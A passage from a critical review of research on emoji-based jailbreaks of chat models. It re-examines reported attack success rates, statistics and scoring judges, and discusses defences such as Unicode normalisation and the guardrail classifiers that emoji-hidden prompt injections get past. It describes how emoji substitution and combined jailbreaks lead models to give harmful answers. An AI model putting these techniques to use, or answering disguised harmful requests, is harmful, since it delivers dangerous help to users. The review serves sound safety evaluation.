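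Cui and colleagues call the drop from restoring the words significant for every model. But the test used only 50 requests, so the drop of eight percentage points for both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro amounts to four requests each. A cautious margin of error for a difference is about 20 points. The true margin is probably smaller because both versions contain the same requests, but only GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B show a drop clearly larger than chance would explain.

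They also argue that decorative emoji have some effect of their own. GPT-4o's ratio was 40% when only the emoji that replaced words were turned back into words, leaving the decoration, compared with 14% when all the emoji were turned into words. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 7B show gaps of about 20 points in the same direction. But Gemini 1.5 Pro's two figures are almost equal, and Qwen2.5 72B's ratio was lower with the decoration, at 10% compared with 30%. The comparison is also between 50 requests and the full collection. The version in words also spells out the decorative emoji, so it begins with words that a normal request wouldn't contain.

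### Requests in other languages

Cui and colleagues used Google Translate to put the words of the 50 requests into Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, and left the emoji unchanged. They avoided using language models to translate because those might refuse or soften the text.

The average harmfulness ratio across the seven models was 51% in English, 48% in French, 44% in Spanish, 43% in Chinese and 36% in Russian. Individual models varied more between languages. GPT-4o's ratio was 76% in French and 36% in Russian, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had its highest ratio, 72%, in Chinese.

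The effect is clearly not limited to English, but it is less clear how much of it comes from emoji in each language, because Cui and colleagues don't report results for the original requests in translation. Some models refuse plain harmful requests less often in other languages. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 11% of such requests in English, 16% in Chinese and 48% in Korean. The small difference between English and Chinese suggests that translation alone wouldn't produce ratios like those above, but the version with emoji turned into words might score quite differently in Russian than in English.

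Emoji are also less universal than this experiment might imply. A model can only use an emoji across languages if it has learned its meaning alongside text in those languages. The translated requests don't test this separately, because a low ratio may mean that the model refused, misunderstood the emoji or received a poor translation.

### Emoji added to known jailbreaks

The same 50 requests served to test whether emoji strengthen existing jailbreaks. Cui and colleagues chose DeepInception, with its fictional scenes, and two automated methods, PAIR and TAP, in which a language model keeps revising a request in response to the target model's answers. They kept the structure of each jailbreak but replaced sensitive terms with emoji and added decoration. The table shows the harmfulness ratio before and after, with the differences recalculated:

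| Chat model | PAIR | TAP | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% to 48% (+8) | 50% to 60% (+10) | 2% to 32% (+30) |
| GPT-4 | 44% to 54% (+10) | 46% to 58% (+12) | 8% to 12% (+4) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% to 64% (+20) | 60% to 76% (+16) | 36% to 60% (+24) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% to 74% (+14) | 58% to 64% (+6) | 8% to 14% (+6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% to 38% (+24) | 6% to 24% (+18) | 6% to 12% (+6) |
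| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% to 66% (+12) | 38% to 52% (+14) | 24% to 26% (+2) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44% to 54% (+10) | 36% to 50% (+14) | 6% to 30% (+24) |

The preprint gives Llama 3 8B's rise with PAIR as 14 points. It is 24, which is what the conference version prints.

The ratio rose in all 21 combinations, by 13.5 points on average, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of these rises are too small to mean much on their own, and only five reach 20 points. The experiment did not include a version with the emoji turned back into words, so rewording could account for part of the gain. It probably matters less here than in the main experiment, because the jailbreaks kept their structure.

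Cui and colleagues conclude that requests with emoji outperform all three jailbreaks. On these 50 requests, emoji without a jailbreak averaged 51%, compared with 43% for PAIR, 42% for TAP and 13% for DeepInception. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, PAIR alone outperformed emoji alone, 54% to 46%.

Combining emoji with an automated jailbreak wasn't much more effective than using emoji alone. PAIR with emoji averaged 57% and TAP with emoji 55%, and against GPT-4o both combinations did worse than emoji alone. Emoji and automated jailbreaks may exploit much the same weakness, which would explain why combining them adds little.

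### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A chat model might answer a harmful request because it didn't understand the emoji. To test this, Cui and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, replaced only the sensitive words with emoji, and asked four models whether the emoji expressed something harmful. GPT-4o recognised the harm in 87% of the requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 81%, Qwen2.5 7B in 65% and Llama 3 8B in 41%.

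Simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4o's harmful answers. If it recognised harm in 87% of requests and gave top-rated harmful answers to 66% of the same requests, it would have done both for at least 53% of them. This is only a rough indication because the two experiments used different rewritings, but the overlap would have to be much smaller for misunderstanding to explain the harmful answers.

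However, recognising harm when asked about it is easier than noticing it unprompted, because the question itself is a hint that something may be wrong. Cui and colleagues also don't report how often the models labelled innocent requests with emoji as harmful, and a model that labelled every request harmful would score 100%. A better test would be to ask the same model about each request it had answered and an equal number of harmless ones.

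GPT-4o recognised the most harm and gave the most harmful answers, followed on both measures by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the order makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can give a usefully harmful answer. Llama 3 8B's low ratio may therefore be due as much to poor comprehension as to good safety training, and a version that read emoji better could be less safe.

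### The start of a refusal

Cui and colleagues then looked for the point at which refusals fail. A chat model produces its answer one token at a time, and the first token often decides whether a refusal follows. They measured the probability of the first token of the refusal that the original request received, and compared it with the probability of the same token when emoji replaced the sensitive words:

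PACT = log P(refusal token, with emoji) − log P(refusal token, original)

PACT (prompt attribution and contribution tracking) is the change in the log probability that the model begins a particular refusal when emoji are added. It is negative when the emoji make that refusal less likely. For example, if the probability falls from 90% to 30%, PACT is log(0.3) − log(0.9), or about −1.1.

The researchers applied the measure to 100 pairs of requests in GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found that emoji consistently lowered the probability. Only the replaced words differed within each pair, so rewording the rest of the sentence can't explain the result. The test therefore isolates the effect of emoji better than the main experiment does, though it measures something narrower.

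A model can begin a refusal in several ways. If it switches from "I can't help" to "Sorry, no", the probability of "I" drops and PACT is negative, but the user still gets a refusal. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the refusal token's exact probability is unknown once it falls out of that group.

Cui and colleagues therefore also searched the complete answers for refusal phrases. The models refused all the original requests but did not refuse some of the versions with emoji. In one example, Llama 3 8B opened with a cooperative phrase but never supplied the detailed content requested. In another, GPT-4o wrote the false claims it was asked for.

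### Comparing the internal representations

Cui and colleagues also recorded the embedding of each request's last token at the model's last layer, before the model began its answer. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together. The original requests and those with emoji formed separate groups. The researchers suggest that emoji may push a request outside the region in which the model has learned to refuse.

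The map is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it. It contains no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the emoji versions moved towards the region of harmless text. The model also prepares its next token in the last layer, so if it is about to refuse one request and answer another, their embeddings will differ there whatever the reason. The separation may therefore be a result of the weaker refusal instead of its cause.

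Yang and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, offer another reason for caution. They translated requests into ten languages and examined how each layer groups them. For this they used the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance a from its own group with its average distance b from the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, and a point equally far from both groups scores 0. Yang and colleagues calculated the score twice at every layer, once grouping the requests by language and once grouping translations of the same request together.

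In the early layers, requests in the same language lay close together. In the middle layers, requests with the same meaning lay close together, whatever their language. Near the end, language dominated again. Meaning dominated most at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 44% and 68% of the way through the network in all seven models.

If emoji behave like another language, a map of the last layer would show two separate groups even when the model had given both versions of a request the same meaning in a middle layer. This explanation would fit GPT-4o's high recognition rate better than the idea that emoji hide the meaning. Yang and colleagues didn't include emoji in the layer analysis, so testing it would still require a map of a middle layer that includes harmless requests.

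### Tokens and web pages as explanations

Cui and colleagues attribute the separate groups to the tokeniser, which splits most emoji into tokens unlike those of the corresponding words. In their view, this creates a second way to express the same meaning in a request.

Different tokens hardly explain the effect on their own, because synonyms and translations have different tokens too, and safety training normally extends to many of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B both split nearly all emoji into several tokens, yet their harmfulness ratios were 66% and 28%. If splitting weakens refusals, requests that use the few emoji with a token of their own should get through less often, but Cui and colleagues don't report that comparison.

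Cui and colleagues' last explanation concerns pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. They searched C4 for the 61 emoji that appeared more than 20 times in the rewritten requests, and used GPT-4o to judge which of the 398 pages they found were toxic. The toxic pages dealt with gambling, fraud, illegal downloads and pornography. The researchers report that 20 of the 61 emoji (32.8%) appeared in toxic contexts, and suggest that this exposure makes models more tolerant of harmful requests with the same emoji.

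The sample averages only between six and seven pages per emoji, or somewhat more if pages contained several of them, so a few spam pages could give an emoji a high toxicity rate. It also lacks a comparison with other emoji, or with pages that contain none. If a third of all emoji turn up on spam pages, the 61 in the requests aren't unusual.

Even a solid correlation wouldn't show whether toxic pages make a model tolerant of an emoji or teach it to treat the emoji as a warning sign. Words for crimes also appear on many web pages about crime, and models refuse requests that contain them. The decorative emoji need a different explanation. Cui and colleagues found the game controller emoji mostly on harmless pages about games, and they think it helps because it makes a request look like part of a game.

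A simpler account fits most of the results. Models learn the meaning of emoji from web pages, including plenty of informal text, and then learn to refuse from a much smaller set of examples written mostly in ordinary words. A model may therefore understand a request with emoji but fail to refuse it because it is too unlike those examples. Cui and colleagues mention this possibility when they compare emoji with rare languages and codes. A researcher could test the effect of the web pages by training two small models that differ only in whether their data includes the toxic pages with emoji, and then giving both the same safety training.

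### Safety training and a retest of emoji requests

Yang and colleagues' results support the idea that too little safety training is part of the problem. They developed a training method called LASA that detects harmful meaning at a middle layer and signals the model to refuse. They also tested it on emoji requests modelled on those of Cui and colleagues, sorted by how closely the emoji matched the original meaning.

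Before extra safety training, the attack success rate was 29% for requests with a close match and 33% for those with a loose one. LASA lowered these rates to 3% and 11%. Four existing training methods also lowered them, to between 3% and 10% for close matches and between 4% and 21% for loose ones, and the best of them did better than LASA on loose matches. The training data for all the methods were in English, Chinese and Korean, and Yang and colleagues don't mention any emoji in them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests written in ordinary language therefore seems to carry over to emoji to a considerable extent.

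Some of the remaining failures may not be harmful. Yang and colleagues print one under the heading "unsafe" but describe the reply as safe. The model had mistaken a set of emoji for an exercise in risk analysis and written a harmless answer. If the scoring model counted other replies like it as unsafe, the rates for loose matches are too high. The test also includes no innocent requests with emoji, so it can't show whether the trained models had become better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse requests containing emoji.

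### Emoji around unchanged requests

In October 2026, Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, reported a larger test of decoration. He started with 300 harmful requests and added a question frame and two emoji around each one without changing its words. These are the shares of answers that contained usable harmful help:

| Chat model | Original | With emoji and frame |
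|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.00% | 0.33% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.33% | 1.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.33% | 1.33% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.00% | 98.67% |

The combined rate for the five models fell from 22.87% to 20.27%, but Mistral 7B dominates that figure because it answered nearly every request, with or without emoji. The other four models together gave 70 harmful answers to the original requests and eight to the requests with emoji. A sixth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, went from three to none. The changes for Mistral 7B and both Gemma models are too large to be due to chance.

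Most of these models responded more safely when emoji surrounded a request. This agrees with the small effect of decoration in Cui and colleagues' test, and it suggests that the models respond to the sensitive words, which remained in place here. Maddula doesn't attribute the improvement to the emoji alone, however, because he added the question frame at the same time, and it made for awkward English around requests that were already complete sentences.

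Unlike the harmfulness ratio, his scoring separates safe responses from failures to understand. A scoring model sorted the answers into harmful help, safe responses, failures to understand and unclear cases. Only two of the 1,500 answers to requests with emoji were failures to understand, so the Gemma models did refuse more often. With encoded text, Mistral 7B's rate of harmful help dropped from 91% to zero because it misunderstood 96.67% of the requests, answering one with a recipe for tomato sauce. The harmfulness ratio alone would have made the model look very safe. Applying the same four categories to Cui and colleagues' answers would show how often Llama 3 8B refused and how often it failed to understand.

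### The chat models of 2026

Maddula tested only small models, most of them one or two generations old, and leaves larger ones to future work. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of emoji in place of words on the leading chat models, so nobody outside the companies can say whether any of them would score close to GPT-4o's 66%.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared harmful requests with rephrased and translated versions, all without emoji, on models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The average rate of unsafe answers stayed between 8% and 13% for every form. Only six of 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a significant change in that rate, and five of those were decreases. The one increase, of 5.9 points, came from translating requests into Chinese for GPT-4o-mini. Rewording alone therefore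 doesn't weaken refusals. The 24-point rise that Cui and colleagues found without emoji probably reflects rewriting designed to make requests look harmless.

More elaborate rewriting still works on some recent models. In the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which recasts harmful requests in other styles, the overall attack success rate was 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30.2% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Because models differ this much even without emoji, a new emoji test would need to include the same requests in words. Otherwise a high success rate for Gemini could be mistaken for a weakness to emoji, as it could have been with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

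## Fifty emoji prompts on four small models, and how success is counted

Cui and colleagues found that emoji requests drew the most harmful kind of answer from Llama 3 8B in 28% of cases. *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Gopinadh and Hussain, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, with a 6% success rate on the same model. Part of the gap comes from how the two teams counted success.

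Gopinadh and Hussain wrote 50 short requests in which emoji stood between words or replaced important ones. They sent all 50 to four small open models: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B. They published the results in January 2026. In August, Gopinadh reported the same success rates and the same test statistic in *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text*, so the two papers describe one experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

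An answer was "successful" if it contained restricted content, "partial" if it was ambiguous or interpreted the request in a harmless sense, and "failed" if the model refused or replied off topic. The last two columns show the share of answers that complied with ethical guidelines, first as printed in the paper and then as recalculated from its definition.

| Chat model | Successful | Partial | Failed | Success rate | Compliance, printed | Compliance, recalculated |
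|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 10% | 66% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 18 | 29 | 6% | 88% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 10% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

### Numbers that don't agree

Gopinadh and Hussain count partial and failed answers as compliant and successful ones as non-compliant. Compliance should therefore be 100% minus the success rate, or 90% for Gemma 2 9B. The paper's figure of 66% would mean 17 non-compliant answers, but it lists only five successful ones. Only the figure for Qwen 2 7B matches the definition.

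The error matters because both papers draw conclusions from it. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* reports the same success rate but very different compliance for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and argues from this that the two models handle ambiguity differently. But under the paper's own definition, two models with the same success rate must have the same compliance.

The significance test has a similar problem. A chi-square test compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if all the models behaved alike:

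χ² = sum of (O − E)² / E

Gopinadh and Hussain report a chi-square of 32.94 and a p-value below 0.001, but the counts give a chi-square of only about 9.4. The four models gave 13 successful answers, 73 partial ones and 114 failures, so the expected counts for each model, if the models did not differ, are 3.25, 18.25 and 28.5. The successful answers contribute 5.15 to the chi-square, the partial ones 3.66 and the failures 0.60. With 6 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.15, which means that differences at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in seven.

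The source of 32.94 is unclear. The printed compliance figures don't produce it either; they give about 24.3. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B have identical counts in all three categories, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the counts are wrong and the compliance figures are right, the models differ by more than chance would explain. The researchers logged every answer, so they could settle this by publishing the labels without the prompts.

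The chi-square test also assumes that the answers are independent, but all four models received the same 50 prompts. A fairer check compares two models prompt by prompt. Gemma 2 9B gave a restricted answer to five prompts and Qwen 2 7B to none, so the two models differ on five prompts, always in the same direction. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16, a p-value of about 0.06. So on the printed counts, even the largest difference between two models falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

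### What 50 prompts can show

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true rate when the sample is small. If p is the observed rate and n the number of answers, the 95% interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives a range of 4% to 21% for five successes in 50, 2% to 16% for three, and 0% to 7% for none. Qwen 2 7B's "complete resistance" is therefore compatible with one success in every 15 or 20 prompts. (The simpler textbook formula would give zero successes a margin of error of zero, which would wrongly imply that 50 failures prove an attack can never work.) These intervals account only for chance, not for any differences between the 50 prompts, which two people wrote, and the prompts an attacker would write.

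Qwen 2 7B also gave more partial answers than any other model. Half of its answers either touched on the restricted subject or were based on a harmless reading of the prompt, and the other half were refusals or irrelevant replies. Its perfect score may therefore reflect poor comprehension as much as good safety training, and Maddula's four categories would have distinguished the two.

The biggest gap in the design is that the models never received the same requests in plain words. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* concludes that tests restricted to ordinary text may understate how vulnerable models are, but supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with ordinary text. Maddula's results suggest that plain requests might have succeeded more often than emoji ones, since Mistral 7B gave harmful help on 91% of his plain requests. He used different requests and a different scoring method, so the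 figure is only a rough guide. But if Mistral 7B answers most harmful requests in plain words, a 10% success rate with emoji means that the emoji made the attack less effective.

Gopinadh and Hussain also measured response times, which averaged 44 seconds for Gemma 2 9B and 25 seconds for Mistral 7B. They suggest that deeper processing of emoji may make a model more vulnerable. A simpler explanation for the slower responses is that Gemma 2 9B is the largest of the four models and they ran it on a modest graphics card.

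### Keywords as a measure of success

A program first sorted the answers using 32 keywords for each category. "Harm" and "attack" indicated success, "safely" and "plan" a partial answer, and "cannot" and "reject" a failure. The sentence "I cannot help you attack anyone" contains both a success keyword and a failure keyword, and the paper doesn't specify which takes priority. The researchers then checked the labels by hand, which probably removed the worst mistakes. They acknowledge that ambiguous answers were hard to classify and that the manual review may have introduced bias. They don't report how many people checked each answer or how often they agreed.

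Most studies that score answers by keywords look only for refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The study tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the answers in three ways. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by keywords, 94 (62.7%) by a trained classifier, and four (2.7%) by a language model with a detailed scoring scheme. It was the most effective of the eight by the first two measures and the least effective by the third.

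The researchers read the 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers gave no help with the request, but the keyword rule counted them as successes because they contained no refusal. The same miscount can happen with emoji prompts, because a chat model may only explain what the emoji mean.

The detailed scheme comes from StrongREJECT, a published method for grading jailbreaks. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

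(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

and Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success. A fairly specific answer (4) that is only moderately convincing (3) scores 5/8, or 0.625, and passes. A reply that only translates the request scores zero, because the scheme treats an answer with no relevant information as a refusal.

Detailed scoring is not always stricter. For DeepInception, the jailbreak that uses fictional scenes, the classifier found no successes and the detailed scheme found 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual answers, so they couldn't determine which result was closer to the truth.

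### Why one model can score 6% and 28%

Scoring alone is unlikely to explain the two results for Llama 3 8B. Cui and colleagues' requests were complete sentences that people had checked for meaning, and they came with an instruction to answer directly. Some of Gopinadh and Hussain's prompts are so short that their meaning depends almost entirely on the emoji. Llama 3 8B often failed to recognise the harm even in Cui and colleagues' requests, and it may have understood fewer of Gopinadh and Hussain's prompts.

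Test results depend on which requests are chosen, even before anyone adds an emoji. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to break. A model that answers harmless requests like these looks unsafe without having done anything wrong. Gopinadh withheld the 50 emoji prompts for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

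The number of tries can matter even more. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try and 60% with 90. With even three tries, a model that gives a harmful answer 20% of the time would score 49% if one success were enough. Cui and colleagues' three runs could have inflated their figures by this much.

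A user who repeats a harmful request enough times may not need a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. With a single answer per request, the success rate was zero by all three scoring methods. When a request counted as successful if any of its 100 answers succeeded, the rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the detailed scheme. One of the researchers also read the answers and put the rate at about 42%, though only by personal judgement. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% from the same model with plain requests and 50 tries each, at a setting that makes answers unusually random. The best jailbreak in the large comparison had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge. To show that emoji help, an attack given several tries therefore has to beat plain requests given the same number.

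Nguyen and colleagues made their repeated requests with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and left its randomness setting at the default. Gopinadh and Hussain also used Ollama and don't mention changing that setting or repeating the experiment. If they kept the default, a second run of the same 50 prompts might have produced, say, two or eight successes for Gemma 2 9B.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which the target model's size, its standing instructions and the format of the conversation all changed the success rate. It also argues that a single rate is incomplete for an attack with many variants. Emoji attacks have many variants, and even the choice between a halo and a devil changed the results in Wei and colleagues' tests of judge models.

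### The same answers under different scoring methods

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much the scoring method affects the reported success rate. The researchers collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini had given to jailbreak attempts, leaving out plain refusals. People labelled an answer successful if it understood the harmful request and answered it completely, and 73 (22%) met that standard. The researchers then applied eight existing scoring methods to the same answers.

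Recall and precision describe each method's errors. Recall is the share of truly successful attempts that the method counts as successful, and precision is the share of attempts it counts as successful that truly are. Together they determine the success rate that a paper using the method would have reported, which the last column gives for seven of the eight methods.

| Scoring method | Recall | Precision | Success rate it would report |
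|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 22% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0% | – | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 26% | 69% | 8% |
| HarmBench, general model with instructions | 81% | 53% | 34% |
| Five-point scale from CodeAttack | 73% | 46% | 35% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 85% | 53% | 35% |
| Harm and compliance score from PastTense | 75% | 40% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | 99% | 24% | 92% |

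CodeAttack and PastTense are jailbreak methods whose inventors devised their own scoring. The eighth scoring method, a yes-or-no question to a language model, also detected none of the 73 successes.

The spread would probably be smaller in an ordinary experiment, because these answers exclude the easy refusals and are therefore harder than average. Even so, the same answers could have supported a claimed success rate of 0% or 92%, depending on how success was counted. The method that relied on Llama Guard found no successes, although human labellers had found 73 complete replies to harmful requests.

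*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scoring methods on these 330 answers and on another 400 that, unlike the first set, included refusals. The five methods that need a general language model all used the same one. The most accurate method was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions, weights them by importance and checks how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 answers and 95.2% of the 330. On the larger set, it counted 5.8% of the failed attempts as successes, and its recall works out at about 90%.

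StrongREJECT came second, with 93.0% agreement on the 330 answers. In Huang and colleagues' test, it had agreed with only 81% of the labels and missed three-quarters of the successes. The most obvious reason for the difference is that the two teams used different language models to apply it. A scoring method's accuracy with one language model therefore may not hold with another.

JailMeter, Huang and colleagues' own method, agreed with 97.3% of the labels in their test but ranked below both JADES and StrongREJECT in Mu's. The two tests again used different language models. Mu also points out that each set of answers came from a team promoting its own scoring method, and the team's idea of success may have shaped both the answers and the method.

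Mu's results are a good general guide for choosing a scoring method, but they give little evidence about emoji. The answers were all in English and came from 12 jailbreak methods, none of which is an emoji attack. Nobody has measured how often JADES or StrongREJECT correctly scores answers full of emoji.

### When the attack also affects the scoring

If emoji make a judge miss harmful answers, an experiment that relies on that judge will undercount successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a judge reports on average:

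reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge counts as successes. Suppose 30% of attempts truly succeed, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 6%, about the same as JADES in Mu's test. The judge then reports a success rate of 0.90 × 30% + 0.06 × 70%, or 31.2%, which is very close to the true 30%. The other rows of the table use invented numbers to show what happens if emoji change the judge's errors.

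| Attack | True rate | Recall | False positives | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 30% | 90% | 6% | 31.2% |
| Emoji, judge misses more | 30% | 60% | 6% | 22.2% |
| Stronger emoji attack, judge misses more | 40% | 60% | 6% | 27.6% |
| Emoji, judge becomes suspicious | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41.0% |

In the third row, emoji raise the true success rate by ten points, but the reported rate is lower than for plain words. With this judge, an emoji attack would have to succeed about 47% of the time to get the same reported rate as a plain-word attack that succeeds 30% of the time. The last row shows the opposite error. The judge treats emoji as a sign of harm, so the reported rate is ten points higher with emoji even though the true rate is the same.

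A fall in recall from 90% to 60% is realistic for some judges, because the open safety models in Wei and colleagues' experiment on fixed texts lost more than that on average. Nobody has measured how emoji affect GPT-4o's scoring of Cui and colleagues' answers, and some of those answers may contain no emoji. The published ratios could therefore be slightly too low, slightly too high or about right.

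Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is right 80% of the time about each of two chat models, both of which give harmful answers to half of the attacks. The judge counts 46% of attacks on the first model as successful and 60% on the second. These figures imply a recall of 76% for the first model and 90% for the second, with false-positive rates of 16% and 30%. The judge is wrong equally often about both models, but its mistakes are mostly misses for the first and mostly false alarms for the second.

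If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the plain attack, this gives (31.2 − 6) / (90 − 6) = 30%. The emoji attack in the second row also comes to 30%, but only if the correction uses the 60% recall measured on emoji answers. With the 90% recall measured on plain answers, the result is 19%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 22.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a correction for another model assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall and the false-positive rate are close together, and emoji that lower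 a judge's recall bring them closer.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains for content moderation. Even if no attempt succeeds, a judge with a 6% false-positive rate will count about three successes in 50, as many as Gopinadh and Hussain found for Llama 3 8B. Their manual check makes it less likely that all three were false alarms, but with so few successes, the measured rate depends heavily on how careful that check was.

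Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each jailbreak method and target model. For emoji, people would have to label separate samples of answers to emoji requests and plain requests. Estimating a recall of 60% to within ten points takes about 100 truly successful answers. If 30% of attempts succeed, people would have to read more than 300 answers to find that many. An experiment with only 200 answers doesn't need an automatic judge, because two people could label every answer independently and report how often they agreed.

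## Cleaning text before a filter reads it

An emoji in the middle of a word is easy to take out again, so an obvious defence is to clean the text before a filter reads it. This is normalisation, which means rewriting text into a standard form, and an ordinary program can do it with fixed rules. The table shows what four kinds of cleaning do to three harmless texts when a program applies each one alone:

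| Operation | air🙂port | My ✈️ leaves at noon | Man detective emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Unicode form (NFKC) | No change | No change | No change |
| Removing invisible characters | No change | Same text, but the plane may lose its colour | A detective and a separate male sign |
| Removing emoji and rejoining | airport | My leaves at noon | Nothing left |
| Replacing emoji with their names | air slightly smiling face port | My airplane leaves at noon | man detective |

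A useful cleaning program has to combine operations and choose the one that suits each emoji, because only rejoining repairs the split word and only naming replaces the plane emoji with a word.

### The standard Unicode forms

Unicode can encode some characters in more than one way. The letter Ç can be a single code point or a C followed by a combining cedilla. The two look identical, but they use different code points and usually become different tokens. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms that remove such differences. NFC and NFKC matter most here.

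NFC turns a C followed by a combining cedilla into a single Ç, and the ohm sign into the Greek letter omega. NFKC does the same and also replaces variant characters with their plain equivalents. It turns the ligature ﬁ into an f and an i, ¼ into 1/4, and the wide letters of East Asian typesetting into ordinary letters.

NFC and NFKC both use a fixed table. They break each character into the parts the table lists for it, put any accents into a standard order, and then recombine letters and accents where a single character exists. A character without an entry stays the same. Most emoji have no entry, so both forms leave "air🙂port" unchanged. The circled letter Ⓜ is an exception, since it counts as an emoji and NFKC turns it into a plain M. Text containing only unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation never changes, so neither form can repair a word split by a space or an underscore.

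NFKC is still worth applying to a filter's copy of the text, because it converts disguised letters to ordinary ones, which restores their usual tokens. Applying it to everything is a mistake, because it also turns 2⁵ into 25, and a chat model given the converted text would do the wrong calculation. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting text to lower case, which helps identify core meaning but isn't always appropriate.

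Joining two texts in standard form can produce one that isn't, because the second may begin with an accent that belongs to the last letter of the first. A service that puts a user's message into a template, or checks an answer in chunks while the model is still writing it, should therefore normalise after joining the pieces.

### Removing invisible characters

Text can contain parts that people can't see on the screen, and a filter may miss them too. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found that text hidden behind emoji got past all six guardrail classifiers in every test.

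The tests used 78 jailbreaks and 476 prompt injections, which are inputs that try to make a model follow instructions its operator didn't intend. Each set went to five of the six classifiers, and an attempt succeeded if the classifier labelled it benign. On average, the classifiers missed 24% of the undisguised prompt injections and 5% of the undisguised jailbreaks (averages calculated from the published detection rates). One classifier, the first version of Protect AI's detector, missed 62% of the undisguised prompt injections. Hiding the text raised both averages to 100%.

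A benign label doesn't show that the target model then obeyed the hidden text. Hackett and colleagues did some checks, but acknowledge that the disguises' effect on the prompts needs more rigorous measurement. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that five chat models with access to tools followed invisible instructions in 0.9% to 47.4% of cases. Without tools, the rates were 17% or lower. GPT-4o-mini, the model that Hackett and colleagues placed behind their classifiers, had the lowest rate. Many of the hidden texts that passed those classifiers may therefore have had no effect on it, although the two studies used different hidden texts. A Claude Sonnet model had the highest rate, so a miss by the classifier could matter much more for that model.

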